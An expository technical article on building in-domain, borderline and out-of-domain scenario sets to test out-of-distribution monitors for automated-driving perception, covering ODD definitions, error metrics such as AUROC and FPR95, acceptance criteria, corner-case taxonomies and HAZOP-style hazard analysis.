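# Compiling edge-case and borderline scenarios to test out-of-distribution detection in automated driving perception

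## What the out-of-distribution signal does and how it is tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in automated driving means recognising, while the vehicle is on the road, camera or lidar input that is unlike the data its perception network was trained on. The detector gives the input a score or flag. This OOD signal should rise when the network's output is no longer reliable. To test it, engineers compile scenarios ranging from ordinary driving, through borderline cases, to situations far outside what the network should have to handle, and check where the signal rises and where it stays low.

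A perception network turns raw sensor data into a description of the scene. The data can be camera images or the 3D point clouds that a lidar produces by measuring distances with laser pulses. The network draws boxes around cars and pedestrians (object detection) or assigns every pixel a class such as road, person or sky (semantic segmentation). It learns to do this from training data, which are recorded scenes in which people have marked the right answers, and its list of classes is fixed once training ends. Cityscapes, a widely used dataset of street scenes, has 19 classes. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) explains that a fixed list is dangerous because lost cargo, a wild animal or debris on the road may fit none of the classes, and the network often gives a wrong answer with high confidence. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) adds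 the example of objects that have fallen from buildings into the narrow streets of Barcelona's Gothic Quarter.

Designers decide how the vehicle responds to a high signal. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) separates active from passive uses. In an active use, the vehicle responds at once by slowing down, handing over to a backup system or requesting help from a remote human operator. In a passive use, the vehicle only logs the scene, and engineers later use the log to improve the system. A signal used for logging may only need to be right on average, but one that triggers braking has to be right in the individual critical scene. Sicking and colleagues note that a slight overestimate of the uncertainty can be welcome there as a safety margin. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues,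 2022) divides the problem of handling out-of-distribution data into three timescales: the immediate decision, the whole trip, and the cycle of collecting data and retraining.

Reacting to an alarm carries its own risks. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives the example of a drone that lands whenever its monitor raises an alarm, and so may come down on a road or in a tree. For cars, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) lists a vacant road shoulder as a possible fallback, but one is not always available. Because a false alarm can trigger a dangerous response, a test has to count false alarms as carefully as missed detections.

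### Three things a monitor may have to detect

A monitor is any component that watches the network while the vehicle drives. People use the word for three different jobs, which *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes.

A monitor can detect three kinds of problem. The first is that the vehicle has left its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of road, weather, light and traffic for which engineers designed the driving function. A monitor for this checks rules, often with data from sensors other than the camera. The second is that the input is unlike the training data, and detecting this is OOD detection in the strict sense. The third is that the network's answer is wrong, whatever the input looks like. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues,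 2022) calls detecting such errors out-of-model-scope detection.

A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) can differ from the conditions its training data covers. For example, a hypothetical driverless shuttle might have an ODD of certain city streets, by day, in dry weather or rain, while its training images come from those streets in summer.

- A diversion sends the shuttle two streets beyond its permitted area. It has left its ODD, but the new street looks like the old ones and the network finds every pedestrian.
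- In November, low sun on wet asphalt produces a glare that no training image contains. The shuttle is inside its ODD, the input is unfamiliar, and the network copes all the same.
- On a June afternoon, in a street that fills the training data, a child steps out from behind a parked van and the network misses her. The place and the image are both ordinary. Only the prediction is wrong.

A position check would catch the diversion and a comparison with the training images would catch the glare. Neither would help the child.

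Failing to detect an exit from the ODD matters even while the vehicle still seems to drive well. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a vehicle that keeps driving outside its ODD without detecting it. If something then fails, there is no guarantee that the vehicle can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which would bring it to a safe state. *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists driving failures and ODD limits as triggers for such a manoeuvre, and adds a category for triggers that the designers never considered.

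Even a perfect OOD detector would miss some wrong predictions, because every network makes errors on familiar input. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector to see how many errors it would catch. They paired each of three standard collections of small images with nine sets of unfamiliar images and ran two network designs. Since they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could reject all of those, accept everything else, and count the wrong predictions this stopped. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, the median share stopped was below 93%, so in most of those runs more than 7% of the errors got through, all of them on familiar images. With altered images, the detector stopped a smaller share of the errors and also rejected many correct predictions. The same limitation applies to driving, but the 7% figure does not, because the test used thumbnails and the share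 depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images.

Dario and colleagues ran all three kinds of monitor side by side on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The set-up is close enough to driving to be instructive. The network erred on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD, one compared image properties such as brightness and saturation with the training images, and one compared the network's internal features with those of its correct detections. Each alone caught errors on 4.0 to 4.6% of all images. Together they caught errors on 9.7%, about half of the total, but they also rejected another 31.1% of all images, on which the network had been right. The monitors therefore complement each other, but a vehicle could not operate with so many false alarms.

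Before labeling test scenarios, engineers have to decide whether the signal should detect unfamiliar input or wrong predictions. Firing in the November glare is correct for the first target but a false alarm for the second. The terminology in the literature makes this choice harder than it should be. According to Dario and colleagues, most methods called "OOD" read the network's internal features or outputs and belong with the monitors for wrong predictions.

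### Kinds of shift and groups of scenarios

Input can be unfamiliar because of a semantic shift, which is a change in what the scene contains, such as an object of an unknown class. It can also be unfamiliar because of a covariate shift, which is a change in how the scene looks while the classes stay the same, such as fog, dusk or a new camera. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) also counts failing sensors as covariate shift. Sinha and colleagues write x for the input and y for the right answer, so under covariate shift p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Their example is a network trained on daytime images and used at night, when the correct label for a tree is still "tree".

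How useful an alarm is depends on this difference. A classifier cannot correctly label an object of an unknown class, so an alarm is always appropriate. In fog, it may well label an object correctly, and an alarm then has drawbacks but no benefit. Researchers disagree on whether OOD detection should cover both cases. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a collection of benchmarks for image classifiers, defines OOD detection by semantic shift and leaves changes of appearance to research on network robustness. That definition seems too narrow for a vehicle, because a pedestrian whom the network misses in fog is as much at risk as one whom it mistakes for something else.

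Sicking and colleagues propose compiling three groups of scenarios. In-domain scenarios lie inside the domain under test, out-of-domain scenarios lie outside it, and borderline scenarios lie so close to its boundary that it is unclear whether they are inside or outside it. The domain may be the performance ODD, in which the network must perform well, or the usually larger uncertainty ODD, in which the signal must be reliable, so whether a scenario counts as out-of-domain depends on which ODD is being tested.

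Testing the out-of-distribution signal differs somewhat from collecting edge cases. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) defines an edge case as a novel or rare situation that still needs specific design attention, where "rare" covers anything a full-scale fleet would meet often enough to be a problem. Some authors reserve "corner case" for a rare combination of individually normal conditions, though many use the two terms interchangeably. An edge case need not be borderline. For example, a sofa on the motorway is an edge case, but it plainly belongs to no trained class. Dusk at the limit of the permitted light is borderline but not rare, since it occurs every evening.

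A signal stuck at its maximum would pass a test made up entirely of extreme scenes, such as a sofa on the road. A test therefore needs in-domain scenarios to expose false alarms, out-of-domain scenarios to show that the signal fires at all, and borderline scenarios to show whether it fires in time.

A second experiment by Dario and colleagues illustrates both failures. They degraded the runway images in steps and tested the monitor that compares image properties. Of the images on which the network erred, the monitor rejected 96% in the heaviest artificial fog but only 37% in the lightest. A test with heavy fog alone would have missed how poorly the monitor catches errors in light fog. With the mildest artificial noise, the monitor rejected practically every image, although the network was right on 68% of them. It also rejected every image at the heaviest noise level, but the network was wrong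 on 82% of those, so a test at that level alone would have made the rejections look mostly justified. The monitor was deliberately simple, so these percentages don't show how well better detectors would perform, but testing only extreme cases could hide the same weaknesses in any detector.

The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution is often a matter of choice. Guérin and colleagues brightened test images step by step and found that a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. They see no objective way to decide whether the images at 80% count as out-of-distribution. Conditions can also move back and forth across a boundary, which still images cannot show. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain* gives the hypothetical example of an ODD that ends at 90% humidity. On a day when humidity hovers around that value, the vehicle may cross the boundary many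 times without perceiving it. A borderline scenario therefore has to last long enough to show whether the signal switches on and off repeatedly in such conditions.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most OOD signals are numerical scores. The engineer picks a threshold, and the vehicle treats every score above it as an alarm. A missed alarm occurs when the score stays below the threshold on an input that should raise an alarm, and a false alarm occurs when the score exceeds it on an input that should not. Lowering the threshold reduces missed alarms but increases false ones.

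Suppose a test set has 20 familiar and 20 unfamiliar frames, and a detector gives them these (invented) scores:

| Score | Familiar frames | Unfamiliar frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 4 |

Raising the detector's threshold from 0.35 to 0.55 reduces false alarms from four to one but increases missed unfamiliar frames from one to eight.

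The usual summary over all thresholds is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false ones. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar frame scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. The frames in the table form 20 × 20 = 400 such pairs, and the unfamiliar frame has the higher score in 356 of them, so the AUROC is 0.89. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. But a vehicle has to run at one threshold, and the AUROC does not measure how the detector performs there.

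FPR95 is the false positive rate at the single threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. There are two possible thresholds, depending on which class the researcher calls "positive".

If the unfamiliar frames are the positive class, the threshold must be set to flag 95% of them, here 19 of 20. This requires a threshold of 0.35, at which four of the 20 familiar frames also raise an alarm, so FPR95 is a false-alarm rate of 20%. If the familiar frames are the positive class, the threshold must be set to accept 95% of them, again 19 of 20. This requires a threshold of 0.55, at which eight of the 20 unfamiliar frames are missed, so FPR95 is a missed-alarm rate of 40% for the same detector and frames. The AUROC is 0.89 in both cases, provided the score is reversed along with the labels.

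Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, call the two versions FPR95-OOD and FPR95-ID, and complain that papers cite one another's results without saying that they have switched versions. Shoeb and colleagues, writing on road obstacles, treat the unfamiliar pixels as positive, as does *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025). Benchmarks for general image classification often do the opposite: Yang and colleagues treat the familiar images as positive, as does *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022). A low FPR95 in a road-obstacle paper therefore means few false alarms, while in an image-classification benchmark it often means few missed detections. In both versions, a detector that cannot tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones scores about 0.95, as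 *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out, and not 0.5 as it would on AUROC.

Even with the convention settled, FPR95 depends on the hardest few per cent of the positive class. In Shoeb and colleagues' comparison on LostAndFound-NoKnown, a set of real road scenes with small obstacles, the method with the best object-level score has an FPR95 of 100%. To detect 95% of the obstacle pixels, the method must lower its threshold so far that it also flags every ordinary pixel. Custom alone does not make 95% a sensible setting for a car. At the 20% false alarm rate of the invented example, a detector processing ten camera frames a second would raise about two false alarms every second of ordinary driving.

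The choice of positive class also determines what data engineers need to set the threshold. They can set it to accept 95% of familiar frames using only recordings of ordinary driving, but a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar frames depends on which unfamiliar frames someone chose for the test set.

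## Specifying the scenario set

Error rates depend on which frames are in the test set, so engineers need a rule for choosing frames before they measure anything. In 2022, Sicking and colleagues at Fraunhofer IAIS and Volkswagen proposed one for testing uncertainty estimators, mechanisms that attach a measure of doubt to a network's output and can be used to signal OOD inputs. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. Nobody seems to have published a trial of the whole procedure since, so there is no evidence yet that teams who follow it build better tests.

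The procedure has five steps:

1. The team writes down in ordinary words what the estimator is for, and fixes the set of inputs on which it has to work.
2. It turns each requirement into criteria that a test can pass or fail.
3. It chooses an estimator whose known strengths fit those criteria.
4. It decides how deeply to test each criterion and where to concentrate.
5. It selects test data, runs the tests and combines the results into a verdict.

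The starting requirement can be too loose to test. One example for an automated vehicle is to "contribute to defensive driving and compliance with the traffic law". In step 2, the team sorts such requirements into ten categories. Some concern the quality of the estimates, such as calibration, the agreement between reported confidence and the actual error rate. Others concern engineering, such as how much computing time the estimator adds.

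After a failed test, the team may change the estimator or the tests, and a team that keeps rewriting its tests will eventually pass. Sicking and colleagues suggest hiding some test cases from the developers, much as the organisers of machine-learning competitions hold back part of their data.

The team uses its compiled scenarios in step 1 to help define the domain, and again in steps 4 and 5 as the natural starting point for test data on critical situations. Reusing them saves work, but a situation that nobody thought of in step 1 will probably be missing from the test as well.

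### Why the signal needs a wider domain than the network

A pedestrian detector designed for daylight doesn't have to find people at dusk, but its OOD signal has to work then, because that is when it should rise. If the performance ODD and the uncertainty ODD had the same boundary, no requirement would cover the signal just outside that boundary, where the vehicle first needs it. The uncertainty ODD is therefore usually larger than the performance ODD and contains it. Sicking and colleagues want tests in the zone between the two boundaries to concentrate on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data rather than from measurement noise.

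The uncertainty ODD also has an outer boundary. Beyond it, the signal is not guaranteed to mean anything, and another safeguard, such as a light sensor, has to switch the driving function off. This boundary matters for the label "out-of-domain". If the network fails on a scenario between the two boundaries, a low signal is a missed alarm. Outside both domains, a low signal breaks no requirement on the estimator, although the vehicle may still be in danger. Sicking and colleagues' explanatory drawing places the out-of-domain points outside both domains.

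### Thresholds and example scenarios

Sicking and colleagues list fixed bus routes, lanes reserved for automated traffic and stop-and-go traffic as examples of under-specified ODDs. Naming a bus route, for instance, doesn't specify whether there will be fog. They think any description of such a complex input space will be approximate and incomplete, and may even contradict itself. They combine two techniques to reduce these problems.

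There are two ways to specify which inputs are in-domain. One is to set thresholds on semantic dimensions, which are properties of a scene that a person can name, such as the lighting or the number and positions of road users. The other is to compile concrete scenarios and sort them into in-domain, out-of-domain and borderline. Thresholds apply to any number of inputs, but they miss properties that nobody thought to list. A concrete scenario includes those properties, although it covers only one case.

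The team then compares each scenario's label with the thresholds. A mismatch may mean that a threshold is wrong, a dimension is missing, or the people who labelled the scenario were mistaken. Sicking and colleagues give less attention to the last possibility.

In an invented example, a company builds a pedestrian detector for city streets by day and sets limits on light and visibility. The limits are rounded from classes that *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) lists for an automated valet-parking system. The performance ODD requires at least 100 lux and a visibility of at least 250 metres. The uncertainty ODD extends down to 10 lux and 60 metres.

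| No. | Scenario (invented) | Light (lux) | Visibility (m) | Domain by thresholds | Domain by the team's judgement | Expected signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noon, people on a zebra crossing | 30,000 | 5,000 | performance | performance | low |
| 2 | Overcast afternoon, crowd at a tram stop | 3,000 | 3,000 | performance | performance | low |
| 3 | Mist, one pedestrian at the kerb | 5,000 | 400 | performance | performance | low |
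| 4 | Fog, same street and pedestrian | 4,000 | 240 | uncertainty only | borderline | between 3 and 5 |
| 5 | Thick fog, same street and pedestrian | 3,000 | 100 | uncertainty only | uncertainty only | high |
| 6 | Very dense fog | 2,000 | 30 | neither | neither | no requirement |
| 7 | Late dusk, people in dark coats | 20 | 3,000 | uncertainty only | uncertainty only | high |
| 8 | Night, street lamps out | 0.1 | 3,000 | neither | neither | no requirement |
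| 9 | Lit underpass at noon, four seconds long | 60 | 3,000 | uncertainty only | performance | low |
| 10 | Carnival procession at noon, people on stilts in animal costumes | 30,000 | 5,000 | performance | uncertainty only | high |

In scenario 4, visibility is ten metres below the limit, and the team can't agree on whether the detector should handle it, so requiring either an alarm or no alarm would be arbitrary. The team can still test that the signal is no lower than in the mist of scenario 3 and no higher than in the thick fog of scenario 5.

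The minimum light level in the performance ODD may be too high, because it excludes the underpass. Most routes across the city have underpasses, so the team wants the detector to work in them. Lowering the minimum to 50 lux would include the underpass and still exclude late dusk, but the team would have to show that the detector finds pedestrians at 50 lux. If it can't, the current limit stays and the vehicle needs another way to get through underpasses.

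The carnival procession meets every threshold, but nobody would expect the network to recognise someone in a three-metre giraffe costume as a pedestrian. The procession has the same light and visibility as the zebra crossing in scenario 1, so no new limit on either could separate the two. Separating them requires another dimension, perhaps the outline of the people in the scene or whether a street festival is taking place, which the operator could look up in the city's calendar.

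The last column is based partly on guesses about how the network will perform. For example, the network may well detect the pedestrian in the thick fog if she is eight metres from the car. A team that wants alarms only for wrong predictions should therefore run the network on each scenario before scoring the signal.

### Boundaries that a program can check

Thresholds written in prose are hard to check for contradictions, and some groups now write them in formal languages. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) translates an ODD from YAML, a plain-text format, into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make all the formulas true at once. If the solver finds none for the ODD alone, the ODD contradicts itself. The solver can also determine whether a specific situation lies inside the ODD when that situation's measurements are added.

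One example is a parking assistant that needs a space longer than 12 metres in a curve. The ODD excludes spaces that have puddles or snow and are also on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. For a snow-covered 13-metre space on the shoulder, the solver correctly reports a conflict. But the same formula would allow a snow-covered space anywhere else. The designers may have wanted that, or they may have written "and" where they meant "or". The solver can't detect this mistake because both versions are free of contradictions. Compiling a scenario with a snow-covered space elsewhere would prompt the designers to check which they meant.

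*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) specifies ODDs in a configuration language from Apple, using the list of attributes in ISO 34503. The program rejects out-of-range values, for example a speed limit of 31 where the template allows at most 30. It also fills in default values for properties that the engineer leaves open, which is convenient but can set a limit on a condition the engineer never considered. Skoglund and colleagues call the work an initial proof of concept, and they have only partly solved how to check whether a test scenario stays within the ODD.

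Both tools take the list of dimensions as given. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derive their dimensions from hazards, starting with a failure, such as not detecting an object, and tracing its possible causes until they reach measurable conditions such as rain or the angle of the sun. This is more systematic than brainstorming, but it doesn't guarantee a complete list. Their table of conditions divides the people in a car park into drivers and pedestrians, so a person in a giraffe costume would count as a pedestrian.

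They also refine the limits with decision trees, which learn rules from simulated drives. The printed rules need checking. For some situations at 60 km/h in dry weather, one rule puts the vehicle inside the ODD and another puts it outside, perhaps because an upper speed limit was left out in print. At similar speeds in heavy rain, visibility of up to 2,615 metres is inside the ODD and better visibility is outside, if the fog value means metres of visibility, as it does in their table of limits. A solver could find the overlapping rules, but a person has to notice the odd visibility rule because it contradicts no other rule, for instance while labelling a scenario with heavy rain and a clear view.

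### Boundaries derived from recorded data

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, work in the opposite direction. They take records of operating conditions and compute the boundary afterwards. Each record is a point whose coordinates are measured parameters. Around each point i they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. The degree to which a new condition x belongs to the ODD is

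α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)).

If x lies between two recorded points and each contributes 0.6, then α(x) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The condition counts as inside if α(x) reaches a cut-off. The team uses held-out records to set the cut-off so that at most a chosen share of future in-domain conditions should fall below it. If the team also has known out-of-domain points, the algorithm narrows the most influential functions until α is small enough at each of those points. This resembles comparing thresholds with scenarios, except that an algorithm makes the correction.

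Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial shapes and on two collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, but not on driving. In one test they removed a region from the aircraft data and checked how many points from it the method would wrongly accept. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the recorded points, accepted 54.7% of them. Their method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once they supplied points from the region as out-of-domain examples. However, at the calibrated cut-off their method recognised only 59% of the valid conditions for one system and 46% for the other, because the records did not cover large parts of the known ODD.

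The method can find combined limits that an expert would struggle to write down, such as a speed that is acceptable only at certain altitudes. But it assumes that the records labelled in-domain are labelled correctly. Christensen and colleagues point out that the result reflects where data are dense, not where operation is safe. An unsafe condition that the vehicle often met would still be counted as in-domain.

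Missing dimensions are a problem here too. If the records contain only light and visibility, the carnival and the zebra crossing at noon are the same point. The method doesn't allow a point to be both in-domain and out-of-domain, and Christensen and colleagues leave such conflicts to the people who manage the data. If the two light readings differed slightly, the algorithm would run and could exclude ordinary noon traffic from the ODD to keep the carnival out. Formal languages and recorded data make the first of the two techniques more precise, but someone still has to compile scenarios and examine them.

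### From scenarios to acceptance criteria

Once the domain is fixed, the team writes acceptance criteria. For Sicking and colleagues, a quantitative criterion is a triple of a data specification, a measure of quality and a threshold. In one of their examples, a car may overtake a cyclist only if it is highly certain that it can keep a distance of one metre. The data specification could then ask for images with at least one cyclist, mostly close to the car and on urban roads. The invented pedestrian detector might have these two criteria:

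| Data specification | Measure of quality | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| City streets by day, visibility of 60 to 250 m, a pedestrian within 30 m | Share of frames with an overlooked pedestrian on which the signal stays low | at most 5% |
| All frames inside the performance ODD on which the network is right | Share of frames on which the signal is high | at most 0.1% |

A measure averaged over all scenes can hide the failures that matter. A common choice, the expected calibration error, groups predictions by their reported confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Suppose a network reports 90% confidence on each of 1,000 scenes and is right on 855 of 900 easy scenes and 45 of 100 critical ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so its calibration error is zero, even though it is wrong on 55 of the 100 critical scenes. Sicking and colleagues therefore recommend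 also computing the measure on subsets, such as safety-critical scenes.

The negative log-likelihood scores each prediction separately. For an estimated position with error e and a predicted standard deviation σ, the score is log σ + e²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and lower is better. If the position is wrong by one metre, a σ of 1 metre scores 0.5 and a σ of 10 metres scores 2.3, but a σ of 0.1 metres scores 47.7. The measure penalises overconfidence far more than excessive caution, which suits a safety application. However, the score depends on both the quality of the uncertainty estimate and the accuracy of the network, so a sensible threshold is hard to find.

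Thresholds are hard to set because safety targets apply to the whole vehicle. A team may know the highest tolerable rate of collisions with pedestrians, but to turn this into a limit for one detector, it has to account for every component in between. Sicking and colleagues concede that this translation needs many assumptions and remains qualitative. The 5% and 0.1% thresholds in the table were not derived this way.

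*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, similarly requires at least one metric for the quality of the uncertainty estimation, with target intervals. Developers can choose whether to add semantic dimensions along which the quality should stay constant. That seems too lenient for a vehicle, since a good average over all weather could hide uncertainty estimates that are useless in fog.

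Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, provide evidence for this worry. They tested a criterion with the same three parts on lidar car detectors, though they didn't test the 2022 framework itself. The detector discards every detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and the criterion limits the share of wrong detections among those that remain, averaged over frames. They chose the threshold on data from one condition, such as near distance, and applied it unchanged to another. When they treated each frame as an independent observation, some thresholds failed to keep the share of wrong detections within the limit after a move to far distance, to rain or to a different dataset and detector. In the rain the AUROC hadn't fallen, so monitoring the AUROC alone would not have revealed the failure.

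Consecutive frames resemble each other, though, so counting them as independent overstates the evidence. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, they could no longer show that any limit was broken, but neither of their datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, contained enough recordings to show that a limit was met. If no wrong detection gets through in n independent recordings, the team can claim a limit α with error probability δ once (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. For a limit of 1% and an error probability of 5%, this takes 299 recordings without such an error for each condition in the data specification.

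Patel and Jung also describe a loophole. A frame counts as error-free if the detector discards everything in it, so a signal that rejects almost every detection meets the limit. In their experiment, the thresholds that still met the limit after a move rejected most of the correct detections. For each success, Patel and Jung therefore also report the share of correct detections kept. The second criterion in the table above closes the same loophole for the pedestrian detector.

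### Four levels of tests

Sicking and colleagues arrange the tests for each criterion on four levels. Technical tests come first and depend little on image content. They check, for example, whether the software flags an impossible negative uncertainty and how long the slowest frames take. Global tests measure average quality over large datasets, both inside the performance ODD and in the zone around it. Suitable data for that zone include blurred images and StreetHazards, a set of simulated street scenes with inserted objects such as sheep and aeroplanes.

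Subset and point-wise tests examine individual situations and the worst few per cent of results. Most of the compiled scenarios belong at this level. Complementary tests cover anything else, such as whether the estimates are equally good for different groups of people.

For the subset and point-wise tests, Sicking and colleagues sort the ways of selecting data into a two-by-two table:

| | Along a distribution | By search or by hand |
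|---|---|---|
| Without descriptions of the scene | Sort an existing test set by the estimator's scores and inspect the extremes | Let an algorithm search for inputs with poor uncertainty estimates |
| With descriptions of the scene | Vary or sort by one named property, such as the distance of a pedestrian | Compile or generate critical situations |

Sorting an existing test set takes little effort and needs no labels for weather or traffic, but it can only find weaknesses that the set contains. A search algorithm can find weaknesses outside the set, but someone then has to work out what the results have in common. Varying one property, such as the fog in scenarios 3 to 5, shows where the signal starts to rise. This method usually requires a simulator, whose images differ from real ones, and it misses situations that are difficult because several things coincide. People can compile those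 situations, such as the carnival, but only if they can imagine them or have seen them before.

Sicking and colleagues also suggest scenes with abrupt light changes, such as a drive into a tunnel, to see whether the estimate changes with the light. Scenario 9, the underpass, should therefore be a video that begins before the entrance and ends after the exit.

In step 5, each test case ends in a pass or a fail, and the team has to combine the results. Sicking and colleagues give no formula for this but ask for a written argument, which may require every criterion to pass or may weight the tests and tolerate a few failures. If the signal stays low during the carnival but behaves as expected in the other scenarios, a team that requires every criterion to pass would reject the estimator, while a team that weights its tests by how often each situation occurs would probably accept it.

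## Scenario lists drawn from expert analysis

Before a team has recorded any data, its scenarios have to come from what people know about roads, sensors and networks. Rahmani and colleagues call this approach knowledge-driven and value it for cases that no dataset contains yet. The carnival procession, for example, is in the invented test set only because someone on the team thought of it. Two techniques make the scenario list depend less on who is on the team. A taxonomy of corner cases gives the team categories to fill with examples. In a hazard analysis, the team works out how each part of the perception system could fail.

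### Corner-case levels

A list of unusual scenes needs a test of relevance. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) counts a scene as a corner case only if it has a relevant object in a relevant location that a modern driving system cannot predict. An aircraft in the sky or a pedestrian behaving erratically far from the car's path is hard to predict but rarely matters for driving. However, Bolte and colleagues' software treated only people and vehicles as relevant, so a pallet on the road would not count as a corner case.

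*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) adopts this definition and sorts corner cases into five levels, roughly in order of how hard they should be to detect. It illustrates the levels with 28 short examples, written almost as stage directions so that a team can record them. The table gives one example for each type.

| Level | Type | Example |
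|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Global outlier (much of the image) | The car turns into a street leading west and the setting sun blinds the camera |
| Pixel | Local outlier (a few pixels) | An autumn leaf lands on the windscreen |
| Domain | Domain shift | A network trained only on city images drives into the countryside |
| Object | Single-point anomaly | A bear stands in a residential street |
| Scene | Contextual anomaly (known object, unusual place) | A tree lies across the street after a storm |
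| Scene | Collective anomaly (known objects, unusual number) | A demonstration fills the city centre |
| Scenario | Risky (known, dangerous) | The car overtakes a cyclist on a street without a cycle lane |
| Scenario | Novel (unknown, harmless) | The car reaches its first railway crossing, and the gates are open |
| Scenario | Anomalous (unknown, dangerous) | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer |

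A single image can show the cases on the lower four levels, but scenario-level cases require video because they unfold over time.

The levels are useful for generating scenarios, but they don't determine when the OOD signal should be high. Overtaking a cyclist is risky but familiar by definition, so the signal should normally stay low. The single-point anomalies include both the bear and a person on crutches crossing at a traffic light. An alarm is appropriate for the bear, but a pedestrian detector has to find the person on crutches. A team that labelled her out-of-domain would be accepting a detector that misses disabled pedestrians. If the training images contain too few people with crutches, the team should collect more.

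Breitenstein and colleagues consider only cameras. Heidecker and colleagues later extended the scheme to lidar and radar by arranging corner cases in layers. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) summarises this extended scheme. The sensor layer contains faults and effects tied to one sensor, such as dead pixels. The content layer covers the domain, object and scene levels, and the temporal layer contains the scenarios. Rahmani and colleagues describe radar ghost objects, which occur when the radar wave bounces off a second surface and the radar detects something that isn't there. These are a natural candidate for the sensor layer. Lidar has trouble with reflective surfaces and returns few points from distant objects.

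Heidecker and colleagues also include a method layer for cases in which a particular model reaches its limits, for example because its training data were incomplete. Experts need knowledge of the model, as well as imagination, to list cases for this layer.

Bogdoll and colleagues note that engineers can't derive corner cases from the ODD description alone, because an ODD is meant to limit what the vehicle may meet. They propose describing each corner case in a machine-readable format. In their sketch of a scene where a passing car hides a pedestrian, the description still includes the pedestrian, with the entry "visible: false". This entry matters for labeling because an image that shows only the car contains nothing unfamiliar. A low camera-based signal on that frame is therefore not a missed alarm, even though the scenario is dangerous.

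### Hazard analysis with guide words

A taxonomy depends on people having good ideas for each category. Chemical engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s and developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of specialists combines an item in the plant, one of its parameters and a guide word, and discusses what the combination could mean. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve, with flow as the parameter and "too much" as the guide word. The HAZOP standard has no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle, so engineers have to adapt the method.

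Perception deserves its own analysis because the rest of the vehicle cannot check it. Molloy and McDermid (2022) explain in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* that the software that chooses the vehicle's actions has to treat the perceived scene as the truth. A correct decision rule can therefore produce dangerous behaviour when perception is wrong. For example, if the network reports an obstacle on an empty road, the emergency brake may stop the car and cause a rear-end collision.

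In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues adapted the method to computer vision in general. They modelled vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets objects and enters the camera, whose electronics turn it into data for an algorithm. Anything that loses information along the way is a potential hazard. The model has seven parts with 52 parameters between them, such as the transparency of the medium. They added ten guide words for space and time, such as "close/remote" and "faster/slower", to the seven standard ones, which include "no", "more", "less" and "part of".

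This gave 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts worked through them over a year. At least three people covered each part of the model and compared their results. The resulting list had 947 meaningful entries, because the experts found several hazards in some combinations and none in others. By 2023 it had grown to over 1,000, according to Zendel's dissertation, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*.

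Most entries are irrelevant to any one application. Zendel and colleagues filtered the list for stereo vision, which calculates distances by matching images from two cameras. They judged 289 entries relevant and 552 inapplicable, and could not decide on the remaining 106 from the images alone. They then searched three public datasets for the 289 relevant entries. KITTI, recorded on real roads, contained 76 of them, or 26%. Two sets of indoor scenes contained 34 and 57. All three datasets lacked many effects of multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor.

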